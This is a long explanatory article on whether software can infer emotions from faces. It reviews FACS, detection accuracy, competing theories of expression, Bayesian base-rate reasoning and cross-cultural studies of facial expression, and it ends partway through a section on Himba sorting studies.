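# Can AI Infer Human Emotions? The Scientific Limits and What They Mean for Preference Learning, Manipulation and Regulation

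## What an emotion recognition system claims to know

An emotion recognition system is software that takes a signal from a person, such as a face on video, a voice, a pulse or a written message, and outputs an emotion. (European Union law uses the term only for systems that work from biometric data, and includes those that infer intentions.) The best-known systems find a face in an image and score it for each emotion on a short list. Microsoft's Emotion API, for example, scored faces for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Microsoft's website described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions." *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by psychologists and computer scientists, cites that line as an example of what it calls the common view, that each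 of a handful of emotions has its own facial expression, so an observer can read the emotion from the face. According to Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science*, some companies have experimented with tracking applicants' faces during job interviews, and police in the United States and Europe have also experimented with emotion detection.

A job applicant might answer interview questions alone, speaking to a webcam. If she lowers her eyebrows and tightens her eyelids, the software may label her "angry," and a recruiter who sees the label may reject her. That rejection would depend on four inferences, although the label looks like a single measurement. The software infers her facial movements from the image, then an emotion word from those movements. Someone then infers what she feels from the word, and what kind of employee she would be from what she feels.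 Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the earlier ones are right.

### From the image to the movements

Long before software described facial movement, psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published a system for doing so, the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), in 1978. They revised it with Joseph Hager in 2002. FACS breaks all visible facial movement into action units (AUs), each corresponding to the contraction of a particular muscle or group of muscles. AU4 lowers the brow, AU7 tightens the eyelids, and AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Several units together make a facial configuration, which one can describe as a scowl or a smile without saying what it means.

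That restraint is deliberate. Erika Rosenberg, who trains FACS coders and edited a book on the system with Ekman, explains in *FACS Background* that coders make no emotion judgments; interpretation comes afterwards. She adds that most facial behaviour probably does not express an internal state. Coding by hand is also slow, which makes automation appealing. One minute of video takes about 100 minutes to code on average, and learning the system takes 50 to 100 hours of self-study, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System*.

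Barrett and colleagues put the agreement between software and expert coders on facial movements above 90% under good laboratory conditions, with the face evenly lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 contest on less controlled images, it fell below 83%. More recent results vary by movement, which matters for the applicant. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained a standard neural network on BP4D+, a widely used collection of face videos, and tested it on people it had not seen. They measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lower when software misses movements or reports ones that didn't occur. The network scored 0.89 on the lip-corner pull of a smile, 0.56 on the tightened lips often included in descriptions of anger, and 0.33 on the lowered brow.

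Some of that gap arises because the lowered brow is rare. It appeared in only about 3% to 9% of the frames, depending on how the researchers divided up the people, and F1 tends to be lower for rare events. On AUC, a measure that is less sensitive to rarity (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), the lowered brow reached 0.81 and the smile 0.94. The network was also a baseline rather than the best available, but even the best published model that Hinduja and colleagues list averages only 0.67 in F1 across all the units. Learning to judge how strongly a muscle has moved is harder still, because the data cover few people. *OpenAHBU* (2026), an open-source toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, learns intensity from two laboratory collections of 41 and 27 people.

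Still, it is easiest to imagine the engineering succeeding at this step. Whether someone lowered their brow is visible on video, and trained coders who check frame by frame can mostly agree.

### From the movements to a word

FACS contains no emotion words, so the link between a lowered brow and "angry" has to come from somewhere else. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit that runs in real time on ordinary hardware and gives action units and an emotion as separate outputs. Other systems go directly from pixels to an emotion word without reporting movements. The word still depends on what the face did, and someone still had to decide which faces count as angry. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), an account of an art installation built around face-reading software, describes the result as "a physical measurement, renamed as an emotion."

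The renaming would be less troubling if everyone used the same definitions. Barrett and colleagues set out five published descriptions of the angry face, and they differ. One that Ekman and his colleagues used in 1983 combines the lowered brow with raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips (AUs 4, 5, 7 and 23). Another, from 2019, leaves out the tightened lids and adds a raised chin and pressed lips. A third, drawn from a study of five cultures, has only the lowered brow and tightened lids. The lowered brow is the only movement in all five. The applicant's face made exactly the two movements in the third description, which, combined with a head tilt, are also the published description of confusion.

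Researchers who use FACS face the same difficulty. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a systematic review of 55 studies of how people react to consumer products, found that the studies inferred emotions from action units in inconsistent ways, and that some departed from FACS altogether.

An emotion word such as "anger" names an emotion category, which groups episodes that look and feel different, from fury at a thief to irritation with a web form. Developers commonly teach their systems the category by showing them faces that people have labelled. These labels record perceived emotion, which is the emotion that observers attribute to a person, whether or not the person feels it. A system that matches the labels has learned to predict which emotions observers will attribute to a face. That might be enough for some purposes, such as telling an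 actor whether a scowl will come across as a scowl, but it is different from knowing how the applicant feels.

### From the word to the feeling

Felt emotion is the emotional state a person is in, which researchers usually measure by asking them. It differs from affect, the general quality of a feeling, which has two dimensions: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. People feel some affect in every waking moment, whether or not they feel an emotion. So the software could be right that the applicant's feeling is tense and unpleasant but wrong that it is anger, since anxiety fits that description just as well.

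Whether a system that displays "angry" is measuring anger is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is named after. One can check a thermometer against other instruments, but there is no comparable check for emotions. Barrett and colleagues conclude that no objective measure of the body or brain reliably and uniquely identifies one emotion category. When people are angry, for instance, the electrical conductance of their skin may rise, fall or stay the same. That leaves self-report, which is also flawed because people are sometimes unaware of an emotion or cannot put it into words.

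This makes the research somewhat circular. To test whether scowls express anger, a scientist must first decide when the participants are angry, and that decision rests on the judgment of the scientist, an observer or the participants themselves. The software's critics face the same problem, because if the applicant denies that she was angry, she may be mistaken, and she has an obvious motive for denying it.

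### From the feeling to the decision

Even if all of these claims are true and the applicant was angry, the employer can't tell from the word on the screen what she was angry about. It could be the question, a memory the question brought back, or the drilling next door. To justify rejecting her for her anger, the employer also needs a claim about work that no improvement in face-reading could establish, such as that people who feel angry during an interview make worse employees.

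A system can skip emotion labels and directly predict what the employer cares about. Suen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, did this with 121 real applicants who recorded video interviews for a company in Taiwan. Their software tracked 468 points on each face at 30 frames a second and learned to predict the applicants' answers to an 18-item questionnaire about how they had behaved in the interview. The questionnaire covered both honest self-promotion and deception, such as inventing experience. The models explained 91% of the variation in the honest scores and 84% in the deceptive ones, and their predictions corresponded more closely to the applicants' answers than the judgments of 30 experienced human resources professionals did.

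These figures are very high for a sample of 121 people, and they would need to be replicated at another company before anyone relied on them. Even if they hold up, the models predict how much deception applicants admit to in a confidential questionnaire. Suen and colleagues have reason to trust the answers, since the employer never saw them and applicants had little to gain by faking. But an applicant who lied both in the interview and on the form would count as honest. As with anger, what is measured differs from what the measurement is called.

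### Four theories of what a face shows

How much a scowl should count as evidence of anger depends partly on why people scowl, and psychologists hold at least four views about that.

Basic emotion theory, which Ekman developed, treats some emotions as evolved kinds, each with a characteristic expression that all cultures share. The usual six are happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. When an angry person doesn't scowl, the theory typically holds that something interfered with the expression, such as a social rule against showing anger at work. Dacher Keltner and others have since extended the list to 20 or more expressions that involve the voice and body as well as the face, and they do not hold that each emotion always produces one face. In a reply to the 2019 review, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in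 New Report* summarises, researchers in this tradition argued that expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six categories one-to-one.

Constructionism, the view of Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell, holds that people construct emotions in the moment from affect, the situation and the concepts they have learned. An angry person might scowl, smile or sit very still, depending on what would help her in that situation. The theory predicts this variation, so on this view there is no underlying "true" expression for software to recover.

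According to appraisal theory, a face reflects how a person is evaluating events, for example as unexpected or as blocking a goal. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in this theory, specific evaluations produce specific facial movements, and observers infer the evaluations before the emotion. The applicant's lowered brow might then mean only that she found the question difficult.

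Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view treats facial displays as social signals. A scowl warns another person to back off, whether or not the person scowling is angry. The display depends on the audience and what the signaller wants from it. An applicant alone with a webcam still has an audience in mind. Some recent work gives the audience a similar role while keeping the idea that emotions evolved. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that whether an emotion has an expression depends on what our ancestors stood to gain or lose by showing it, and that jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression.

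The theories disagree about where the variation comes from, but an employer doesn't have to take a side. The employer needs to know the probability that an applicant who scowls is angry.

### Reliability, specificity and the base rate

If *E* is "the applicant is angry" and *X* is "she scowls," reliability is how often the facial configuration occurs when the emotion is present, P(*X* | *E*), where the bar means "given." Specificity is how often the configuration is absent when the emotion is absent, 1 − P(*X* | not *E*). Barrett and colleagues grade both by a convention in which rates of 70% to 90% are strong evidence for the common view, 40% to 69% moderate and 20% to 39% weak. They also require results to generalise across studies and populations and to be valid, meaning that the person really is in the emotional state in question.

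Neither rate is what the recruiter wants. Both start from the emotion and ask about the face. The recruiter has the face and wants the emotion, P(*E* | *X*), which psychologists call a reverse inference. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

$$P(E \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(X \mid E)\,P(E) + P(X \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

The top line is the share of all moments in which the applicant is angry and scowling. The bottom line is the share in which she scowls for any reason. The rule is easier to think about in terms of odds:

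$$\frac{P(E \mid X)}{P(\text{not } E \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid E)}{P(X \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)}$$

The face contributes only the first factor on the right. If someone scowls all day, her scowl has perfect reliability, since it is there every time she is angry. But it is also there when she isn't angry, so the first factor equals 1 and seeing the scowl should not change anyone's estimate of how likely she is to be angry.

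The second factor is the base rate, which is how common anger is in a given setting and doesn't depend on the quality of the software. A scowl at a complaints desk is much more likely to indicate anger than a scowl in a job interview, because more of the people at the complaints desk are angry. This is true even if the camera is the same and neither angry people nor calm people scowl more often in one setting than in the other. Where anger is rare, calm moments so outnumber angry ones that most scowls can come from calm people, even if they scowl only occasionally while concentrating.

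Specificity also depends on the setting, because people who are not angry may scowl for other reasons, such as confusion, indigestion or a bright window behind the screen. An experiment that compares angry participants only with frightened ones estimates specificity from how often frightened people scowl. That estimate may not apply to interviews, where many people may scowl because they are thinking hard.

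The software, finally, does not observe the scowl itself. It has an image, *I*, from which it estimates the configuration. If the image bears on anger only through the configuration *c*, the steps combine like this:

$$P(E \mid I) = \sum_{c} P(E \mid c)\,P(c \mid I)$$

A perfect movement detector would make P(*c* | *I*) equal to 1 for the true configuration and 0 for all the others. The sum would then reduce to P(*E* | *c*), the probability that someone with that face is angry. To calculate this with Bayes' rule, the recruiter would still need to know how often people scowl when they are angry and how often they scowl when they are not.

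## Do people's faces show what they feel?

To find out how often angry people scowl, researchers typically film volunteers as they watch a film clip or go through something unpleasant. The volunteers report what they felt, and coders note which facial movements they made. Barrett and colleagues reviewed this research for the six emotions usually studied. They concluded that people scowl when angry, smile when happy and frown when sad more often than chance would predict, but that most of the time they do something else.

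The main figures come from meta-analyses by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, psychologists in Madrid who pooled earlier experiments. Their 2018 version covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the predicted facial configuration appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In an earlier, smaller version, fear was the only emotion whose predicted configuration appeared no more often than chance.

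The most recent version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), separates complete expressions from partial ones. On average, complete expressions appeared in 13% of episodes of the emotion. Including partial expressions, such as a lowered brow without the tightened lips, raised the figure to 23%. By the convention Barrett and colleagues use, 23% is weak support for the common view and 13% is no support.

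*Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which Fernández-Dols and his colleagues showed people the scene in *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson's character comes after his wife with an axe. One of the 14 viewers who reported only disgust made the predicted face, compared with none of the 11 who reported surprise and both of the two who reported fear. The groups are tiny, but the scene is intense.

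The evidence for specificity is weaker. Barrett and colleagues could not grade it for adults' spontaneous expressions because most researchers never reported how often the predicted face appeared when the emotion was absent. The available evidence is not encouraging. In one experiment that *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites, participants smiled during both a delightful task and a frustrating one.

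### How strong is a correlation of 0.30?

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, argue instead that the same meta-analytic data support a link between emotions and faces. Durán and Fernández-Dols had counted how often faces and emotions coincided, and had also found an average correlation of 0.30 between how intensely people felt an emotion and how intensely they showed the predicted face. Witkower and colleagues point out that the associations in the meta-analysis are as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

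Witkower and colleagues also object to what the meta-analysis left out. Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded from their main analyses experiments that followed the same person across different moments, and they did not count studies of amusement as studies of happiness. The first exclusion could matter a good deal, because some people's faces move much more than others', and comparing each person with herself removes that difference. Witkower and colleagues expect that a fuller set of studies would have produced larger effects.

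The link between feeling an emotion and showing the predicted face is probably real and, by the standards of psychology, substantial. But squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so with a correlation of 0.30, about 91% of the variation in how strongly people show the predicted face is unrelated to how strongly they report feeling the emotion. The correlation would have to reach about 0.7 for the shared part to be half. A correlation of 0.30 is enough for psychologists who want to know whether emotions and faces are connected at all, but not for an employer who wants to know whether one applicant is angry. Most of the effects in Witkower and colleagues' comparison were never meant for diagnosing individuals either.

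### The faces people think they make

Researchers get much clearer results when they ask people to pose. Barrett and colleagues describe two such studies, one with students in Canada and Gabon and one with students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. The students heard or read a short description of an emotion and made the face they thought they would make. Their poses agreed moderately to strongly with the predicted faces for anger, fear and surprise, weakly to moderately for happiness, and weakly for disgust and sadness.

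That ranking doesn't match the meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols, which found the closest link between feeling and face for disgust and the loosest for surprise. People can easily pose a surprised face that they seldom make when surprised, but they are worse at posing disgust, the emotion that shows most on the face. Poses seem to reflect what people believe about expressions, and some of those beliefs may come from the posters, emojis and television programmes that spread the common view.

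Even posed expressions are less clear when the instructions are less direct. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants who worked from photographs showed all the target emotions clearly, but those who worked from written scenarios clearly showed only happiness and surprise.

Neurological evidence also supports distinguishing posed from spontaneous expressions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, describe patients with brain damage who can smile on request but don't smile when something pleasant happens, and others with the reverse problem. The face has separate pathways for voluntary movement and for responses to feeling. This is good evidence that emotion can move the face without any decision to communicate, a part of basic emotion theory that critics sometimes neglect. In most people, however, the two pathways work together.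 Dawel and colleagues conclude that expressions are rarely a pure readout of emotion, and that the link between feeling and face is weak and variable.

### Babies, blind people and remote communities

If expressions evolved, they should appear in people who have had little chance to learn them. The strongest test would be to film people in remote communities during real emotional episodes. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had done this.

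In one experiment with posed expressions, Ekman asked members of the Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story. He then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six words to name the emotion. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), a review, describes the students' accuracy as high. It was 73% for happiness and 68% for sadness, but 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would produce about 17%.

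Babies are also a useful test because they can't hide a feeling to be polite. In a study of one-year-olds, an experimenter held down the baby's arm to provoke anger. Only 24% of the babies made the movements predicted for anger, while 54% made those predicted for surprise and 25% those predicted for joy. Some babies made more than one kind. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the movements predicted for fear and 37% those for joy. In another study, 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan made the same faces when a toy gorilla growled at them as when someone restrained their arms, although observers who watched the babies' bodies judged them afraid of the gorilla and angry at being restrained.

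Babies can't say how they feel, so some of those whose arms were restrained may have been surprised or amused rather than angry. This uncertainty weakens the studies as evidence against basic emotion theory, but it also weakens older studies that seemed to support the theory. Barrett and colleagues think babies' faces, together with their voices and movements, reliably signal distress, interest and arousal, which are closer to affect than to particular emotions.

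Older children may express anger more often with their voices than with their faces. Researchers filmed families at home for four days and looked at moments likely to involve anger, such as squabbles between siblings or a parent's refusal. Children raised their voices in 42% of these moments and whined in about 21%, but scowled in only 16%. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, who still defend basic emotion theory, accept in *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that the signal may lie in the voice, posture or touch. That may save the theory, but software that analyzes only faces would still miss those signals.

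People who have been blind from birth cannot have copied expressions by sight. The 13 better-designed studies that Barrett and colleagues discuss suggest that blind and sighted people move their faces in similar ways during emotions. This is some evidence that expressions have an unlearned basis, although blind people can learn about them from conversation and books. But both groups made the predicted configurations with weak reliability at best and no specificity. The groups differed mainly when posing expressions, where sighted people came closer to the textbook faces for negative emotions.

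### Smiling for an audience

Fridlund's behavioural ecology view holds that facial expressions are signals to other people. It predicts that happy people will smile mostly when someone is there to see the smile, which can be tested outside a laboratory.

Winning athletes are convenient to study because they have an obvious reason to be happy and spend time both in front of spectators and away from them. In 1995 Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda reported that Olympic medallists smiled when they stood on the podium facing the audience, but not while they waited behind it or when they turned away towards a flag. The researchers presumed that the medallists were happy throughout. In two later studies, researchers asked winning judo fighters how happy they were and looked for Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips and which many people regard as the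 sign of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study produced one, all while interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 produced one. Engagement with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Basic emotion theory can explain some of this, since social rules can suppress an expression and people may feel they shouldn't grin at a solemn moment such as standing before their flag. The athletes waiting behind the podium are harder to explain this way, because it isn't clear why they would hide their joy at having won a medal. However, Dawel and colleagues note that people are still more likely to smile when happy than when not, and an athlete who had just lost would presumably smile less in front of the same crowd.

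A 2021 article argued that the Duchenne smile reliably signals positive emotion. In reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examines the studies behind that claim and finds most of them inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. It concludes that no single empirical article shows such smiles to be *solely* a sign of felt pleasure. That is a strict test, because a smile can be a useful sign of pleasure even if it sometimes means something else. Still, people can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose when they aren't happy, and they often smile this way to show friendliness or submission, as they might in a job interview.

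### What actors do with a story

Laboratory provocations may be too weak, and poses too crude, to bring out the range of expressions people really make. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, tried to avoid both problems by using two books of portraits by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given well-known actors detailed situations to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Barrett, a co-author of the study, stresses in Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* that the scenarios contained no emotion words, so the actors had no named emotion to act out.

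The researchers used 604 photographs. They asked 839 people to read the scenarios without the pictures and rate how strongly each would evoke 13 emotions, and they assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest rating. Three expert coders recorded the action units in each photograph by hand. (The team had hoped to use software for this, but the coders found that it systematically got certain movements wrong.) They then scored the match between the actor's face and the face predicted for that emotion:

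$$m = \frac{2 \times \text{number of action units the two faces share}}{\text{total number of action units in both faces}}$$

A score of 1 means the faces are identical and 0 means they have nothing in common. If the predicted anger face has units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and the actor shows only 4 and 7, as the job applicant did, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Le Mau and colleagues treated 0.4 as the start of moderate reliability. Of the six usual emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise reached it. The table compares these results with those for spontaneous faces and students' poses.

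| Emotion | Spontaneous faces (Barrett and colleagues) | Students' poses (Barrett and colleagues) | Actors' median match (Le Mau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Weak | Moderate to strong | Below 0.4 |
| Disgust | Weak | Weak | Below 0.4 |
| Fear | No better than chance | Moderate to strong | 0.44 |
| Happiness | Weak | Weak to moderate | 0.50 |
| Sadness | Weak | Weak | Below 0.4 |
| Surprise | Weak | Moderate to strong | 0.44 |

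Stronger emotions did not produce faces that matched the textbook expressions more closely. The average match across all 13 emotions was 0.30 for the 444 most intense scenarios, compared with 0.32 for the full set.

The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all their scowls came in scenarios about something else. Le Mau and colleagues call that half a false positive rate, but it is a share of all scowls, so it depends on how many of the scenarios involved anger. Anger had 128 scenarios, more than any other emotion. Most studies leave out how often people scowl in situations that don't involve anger, but a rough estimate is possible here. If the actors scowled in about 38 of the 128 anger scenarios, and about as many scowls fell among the other 476 scenarios, then they scowled in roughly 8% of those. Scowls were nearly four times as common in anger scenarios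 as in the others, so a scowl is some evidence of anger, but a judge who called every scowling actor angry would still have been wrong about half the time.

The team also used an algorithm to group the scenarios by emotional profile, and chose the number of groups that made the faces within each group most alike. Of the 34 groups with at least moderately consistent faces, only one had faces that closely resembled a textbook expression, which was fear. This evidence is limited because most of the groups with the most consistent faces had only two to four photographs, and a few faces can resemble each other by chance.

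The actors were portraying emotions they may not have felt, and still photographs miss how a face changes. A photographer choosing portraits for a book might also prefer unusual expressions to obvious ones. But the actors' 30% figure for anger is close to the one Le Mau and colleagues take from meta-analyses of ordinary people, so acting alone is unlikely to explain it.

### Six million videos

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), the largest study of faces in everyday life, seems at first to suggest the opposite. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues at Google analysed six million public videos from 144 countries to find out whether people in different places make similar faces in similar situations.

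English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and chose words such as "awe," "pain" or "triumph" for the faces in them. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain that the raters received no training or definitions because the researchers wanted to capture how an average person would perceive a face. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the raters' labels from how a face moved during the clip, and kept the 16 labels it predicted best.

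A second network identified the context of each video, such as a wedding, a practical joke or someone lifting weights. It distinguished 653 contexts in a first set of three million videos, all recorded on mobile phones. For each of 12 world regions, the researchers calculated how strongly each of the 16 expressions was associated with each context. Faces labelled "amusement" were more common in videos of practical jokes, "awe" in videos of fireworks, and "triumph" at sporting events. The researchers found that these patterns of association were about 70% preserved across regions, and that all 16 expressions had distinct associations that were found around the world.

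The network that identified the contexts analysed the videos with faces included, so it might have identified a "wedding" partly from people's smiles. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis on another three million videos, with a network that used only titles and descriptions to sort them into 1,953 contexts. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that the pattern was similar but slightly weaker, which Cowen attributes to text being a less accurate guide to context.

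The 70% measures how similar the pattern of associations between facial expressions and situations is from one region to the next. A University of California article by Yasmin Anwar incorrectly describes it as the share of facial expressions that cultures have in common when people respond to situations. Associations can be similar across regions and still be weak. Suppose faces labelled "joy" appeared in 12% of wedding videos and 10% of all other videos in every region. The association would be the same everywhere, but an observer could infer almost nothing from a joyful face about whether there was a wedding.

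More importantly, nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A wedding guest may smile because she is happy or because she wants to be polite. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper for the journal, told Scientific American that a relation between faces and contexts is far from a readout of emotion. Cowen agreed that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements." He added that the same expression at a sports event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

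Barrett objects to the labels. All the raters came from one country and had to choose from a list of emotion words, so they labeled a face "anger" rather than "scowl." The network then applied these raters' beliefs to the whole world. Cowen and Prasad report that the network performed equally well across demographic groups, which is reassuring about one kind of bias. But their check compares the network's output with other people's labels, so it can't show that the labels match feelings.

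The study does show that people's faces vary with their situations in broadly similar ways across the regions studied, which would be hard to explain if expressions were arbitrary local customs. Keltner told Anwar that the result supports Darwin's idea of universal expression. It supports Fridlund's view almost as well, because weddings, pranks and matches all have an audience, and many of the people in the videos knew someone was filming. Cowen and Prasad also found that neighbouring regions tended to be more alike than distant ones, and they suggest that the spread of human culture may be part of the reason.

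A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded both people's faces and their reports of what they felt. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched evocative videos, which produced 45,231 facial reactions. Their reports varied along 21 dimensions, and their faces predicted at least 12 of these. That is a much richer link than a one-to-one match between six emotions and six faces, but the abstract also reports "massive individual differences in experience."

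Lindquist, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The cultural evolution of emotion*, are less impressed by a preprint with a very similar design. Its researchers used one culture's facial movements to predict the other culture's reported feelings. At first, English speakers' faces predicted essentially none of the variation in Japanese speakers' reports, and Japanese speakers' faces predicted 29% of the variation in English speakers' reports. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how intensely each group expresses itself, the figures rose to 45% and 37%. This suggests that part of the gap between cultures is in how much people show. But Lindquist and colleagues point out that more than half of the variation remained unexplained even after the adjustment.

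### What a scowl is worth

These findings make it possible to put plausible numbers into Bayes' rule. The following example is illustrative. Suppose that people scowl 30% of the time when they are angry, which is about what the actors did, and 10% of the time when they are not, which is slightly more than the rough figure for the actors. Suppose also that people in some setting are angry 5% of the time. Then

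$$P(\text{anger} \mid \text{scowl}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.05}{0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.015}{0.110} \approx 0.14$$

In 1,000 moments, people would be angry in 50 and would scowl in 15 of those. They would also scowl in 95 of the 950 moments when they were not angry. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong for 95 of the 110 scowls, or about 86% of the time.

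A scowl is some evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5% to 14%. In the next table, reliability stays at 30% while the base rate and specificity vary. Each cell gives the probability that a scowling person is angry.

| How often people are angry | Calm people scowl 2% of the time (specificity 98%) | 5% (specificity 95%) | 10% (specificity 90%) | 20% (specificity 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
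| 1% | 13% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 14% | 7% |
| 20% | 79% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 50% | 94% | 86% | 75% | 60% |

("Calm" here means only "not angry.")

The bottom row resembles the many experiments in which half the trials involve anger, and under those conditions a scowl looks like a good sign of anger. The table is also a reason for caution about the conventional grades. A specificity of 90% counts as strong evidence for the common view, but when people are angry 5% of the time, it produces more than six false alarms for every correct detection.

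Even if every angry person scowled, only about a third of scowls would indicate anger at the 5% base rate, assuming calm people still scowled 10% of the time. Reducing scowling among calm people would help more than improving reliability. With reliability at 30%, a scowl would be more likely than not to mean anger if calm people scowled less than 1.6% of the time.

An employer who tried to use the software to confirm that an applicant was calm would learn even less. Of the 890 moments without a scowl, 35 would be angry ones, so seeing no scowl would lower the probability of anger from 5% to about 4%.

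## Do people everywhere read faces the same way?

A scowl is weak evidence of anger, yet most people who see a photograph of one will say that the person looks angry. Much of the support for basic emotion theory comes from studies of such judgments. Psychologists showed photographs of faces to people in many countries, found that they largely agreed on which emotion each face expressed, and inferred that the expressions are part of human nature. The argument convinced most of the field. *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues) cites a 2014 survey in which a large majority of emotion researchers endorsed the claim that all humans recognise certain emotions from certain faces.

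### Ekman's studies in New Guinea

In the late 1960s Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, separately showed photographs of faces to people in several countries and asked which emotion word fitted each one. Silvan Tomkins advised both men but told neither about the other, so Ekman (1993) regards their findings as independent replications. People in Western and Eastern countries mostly chose the same words. But they might have learned the expressions from the same films and magazines, so Ekman also tested people who had seen little foreign media.

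*Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a Penn State textbook chapter, reproduces the results that Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen published in 1969. The figures below are the percentages of people who chose the word the researchers expected. Guessing would produce about 17%.

| Expected word | United States | Japan | Fore, New Guinea (tested in Pidgin) | Sadong, Borneo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
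| Happiness | 97% | 87% | 99% | 92% |
| Anger | 69% | 63% | 56% | 64% |
| Sadness | 73% | 74% | 55% | 52% |
| Fear | 88% | 71% | 46% | 40% |
| Surprise | 91% | 87% | 38% | 36% |
| Disgust or contempt | 82% | 82% | 29% | Not among the top two answers |

The Fore and the Sadong agreed with everyone else about smiles. They did worse than the Americans and Japanese on most other faces, though usually much better than chance.

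For a second study, published in 1971, Ekman and Friesen worked with Fore people who had less contact with outsiders, and they replaced the list of words with short stories. An adult might hear "His friends have come and he is happy" and then choose one of three photographs, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Between 86% and 100% chose the expected face for happiness, depending on which other faces were shown, and between 82% and 87% did so for anger. The results for fear depended heavily on the other faces. The fear story described a person alone and unarmed in a house with a wild pig standing in the doorway. Between 64% and 87% of adults picked the frightened face when neither of the other faces showed surprise, but only 28% to 52% picked it when one of them did.

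People often remember the study as more decisive than it was. For example, *Mapping the passions* (Cowen, 2019), a dissertation by one of the researchers behind the study of six million videos, puts accuracy between 80% and 90% for all six expressions. That range is roughly right for happiness and anger, but not for fear or surprise.

### How a list of answers raises agreement

Critics have long objected that these tests make agreement look stronger than it is. Someone who has already used "happy," "sad" and "angry" for earlier photographs can get the next one right by elimination.

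A person can also score well by recognising only affect. Crivelli and colleagues give the example of someone who can tell only that a face shows an unpleasant, agitated feeling. Of the six usual words, only "afraid," "angry" and "disgusted" fit. Guessing among those three would produce the expected answer 33% of the time, twice the rate for guessing among six. The Sadong scored 40% for fear, which is not much higher.

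Affect can't explain everything the Fore did. In one version of the anger story, 31 adults chose between an angry, a frightened and a sad face. Someone who relied on affect could rule out the sad face, which is less agitated, but would then have to guess between the other two. But 87% chose the angry face, so they evidently saw more in it than unpleasantness and agitation. The story said the man was "about to fight," however, so they may have matched the face to an action rather than a feeling.

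In *The Importance of Context*, Barrett and Gendron also argue that the words and stories may teach people the concepts the experiment is supposed to test. They point to a study of vocal sounds among the Himba, a people of northwestern Namibia. Each participant first heard a story and had to explain how the person in it felt. Only those who gave the intended answer could go on to the sounds. They heard the same target sound in trial after trial, so they could learn during the experiment which sound the researchers had in mind.

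### Himba piles and Trobriand children

Researchers can avoid supplying the answers by letting people sort photographs however they like. Gendron, Barrett and two colleagues asked Himba participants to sort pictures of facial expressions. Crivelli and colleagues recount that participants who sorted freely made different piles from a Western comparison group. Participants who were first told about the emotion concepts the researchers had in mind made piles more like the Western ones.

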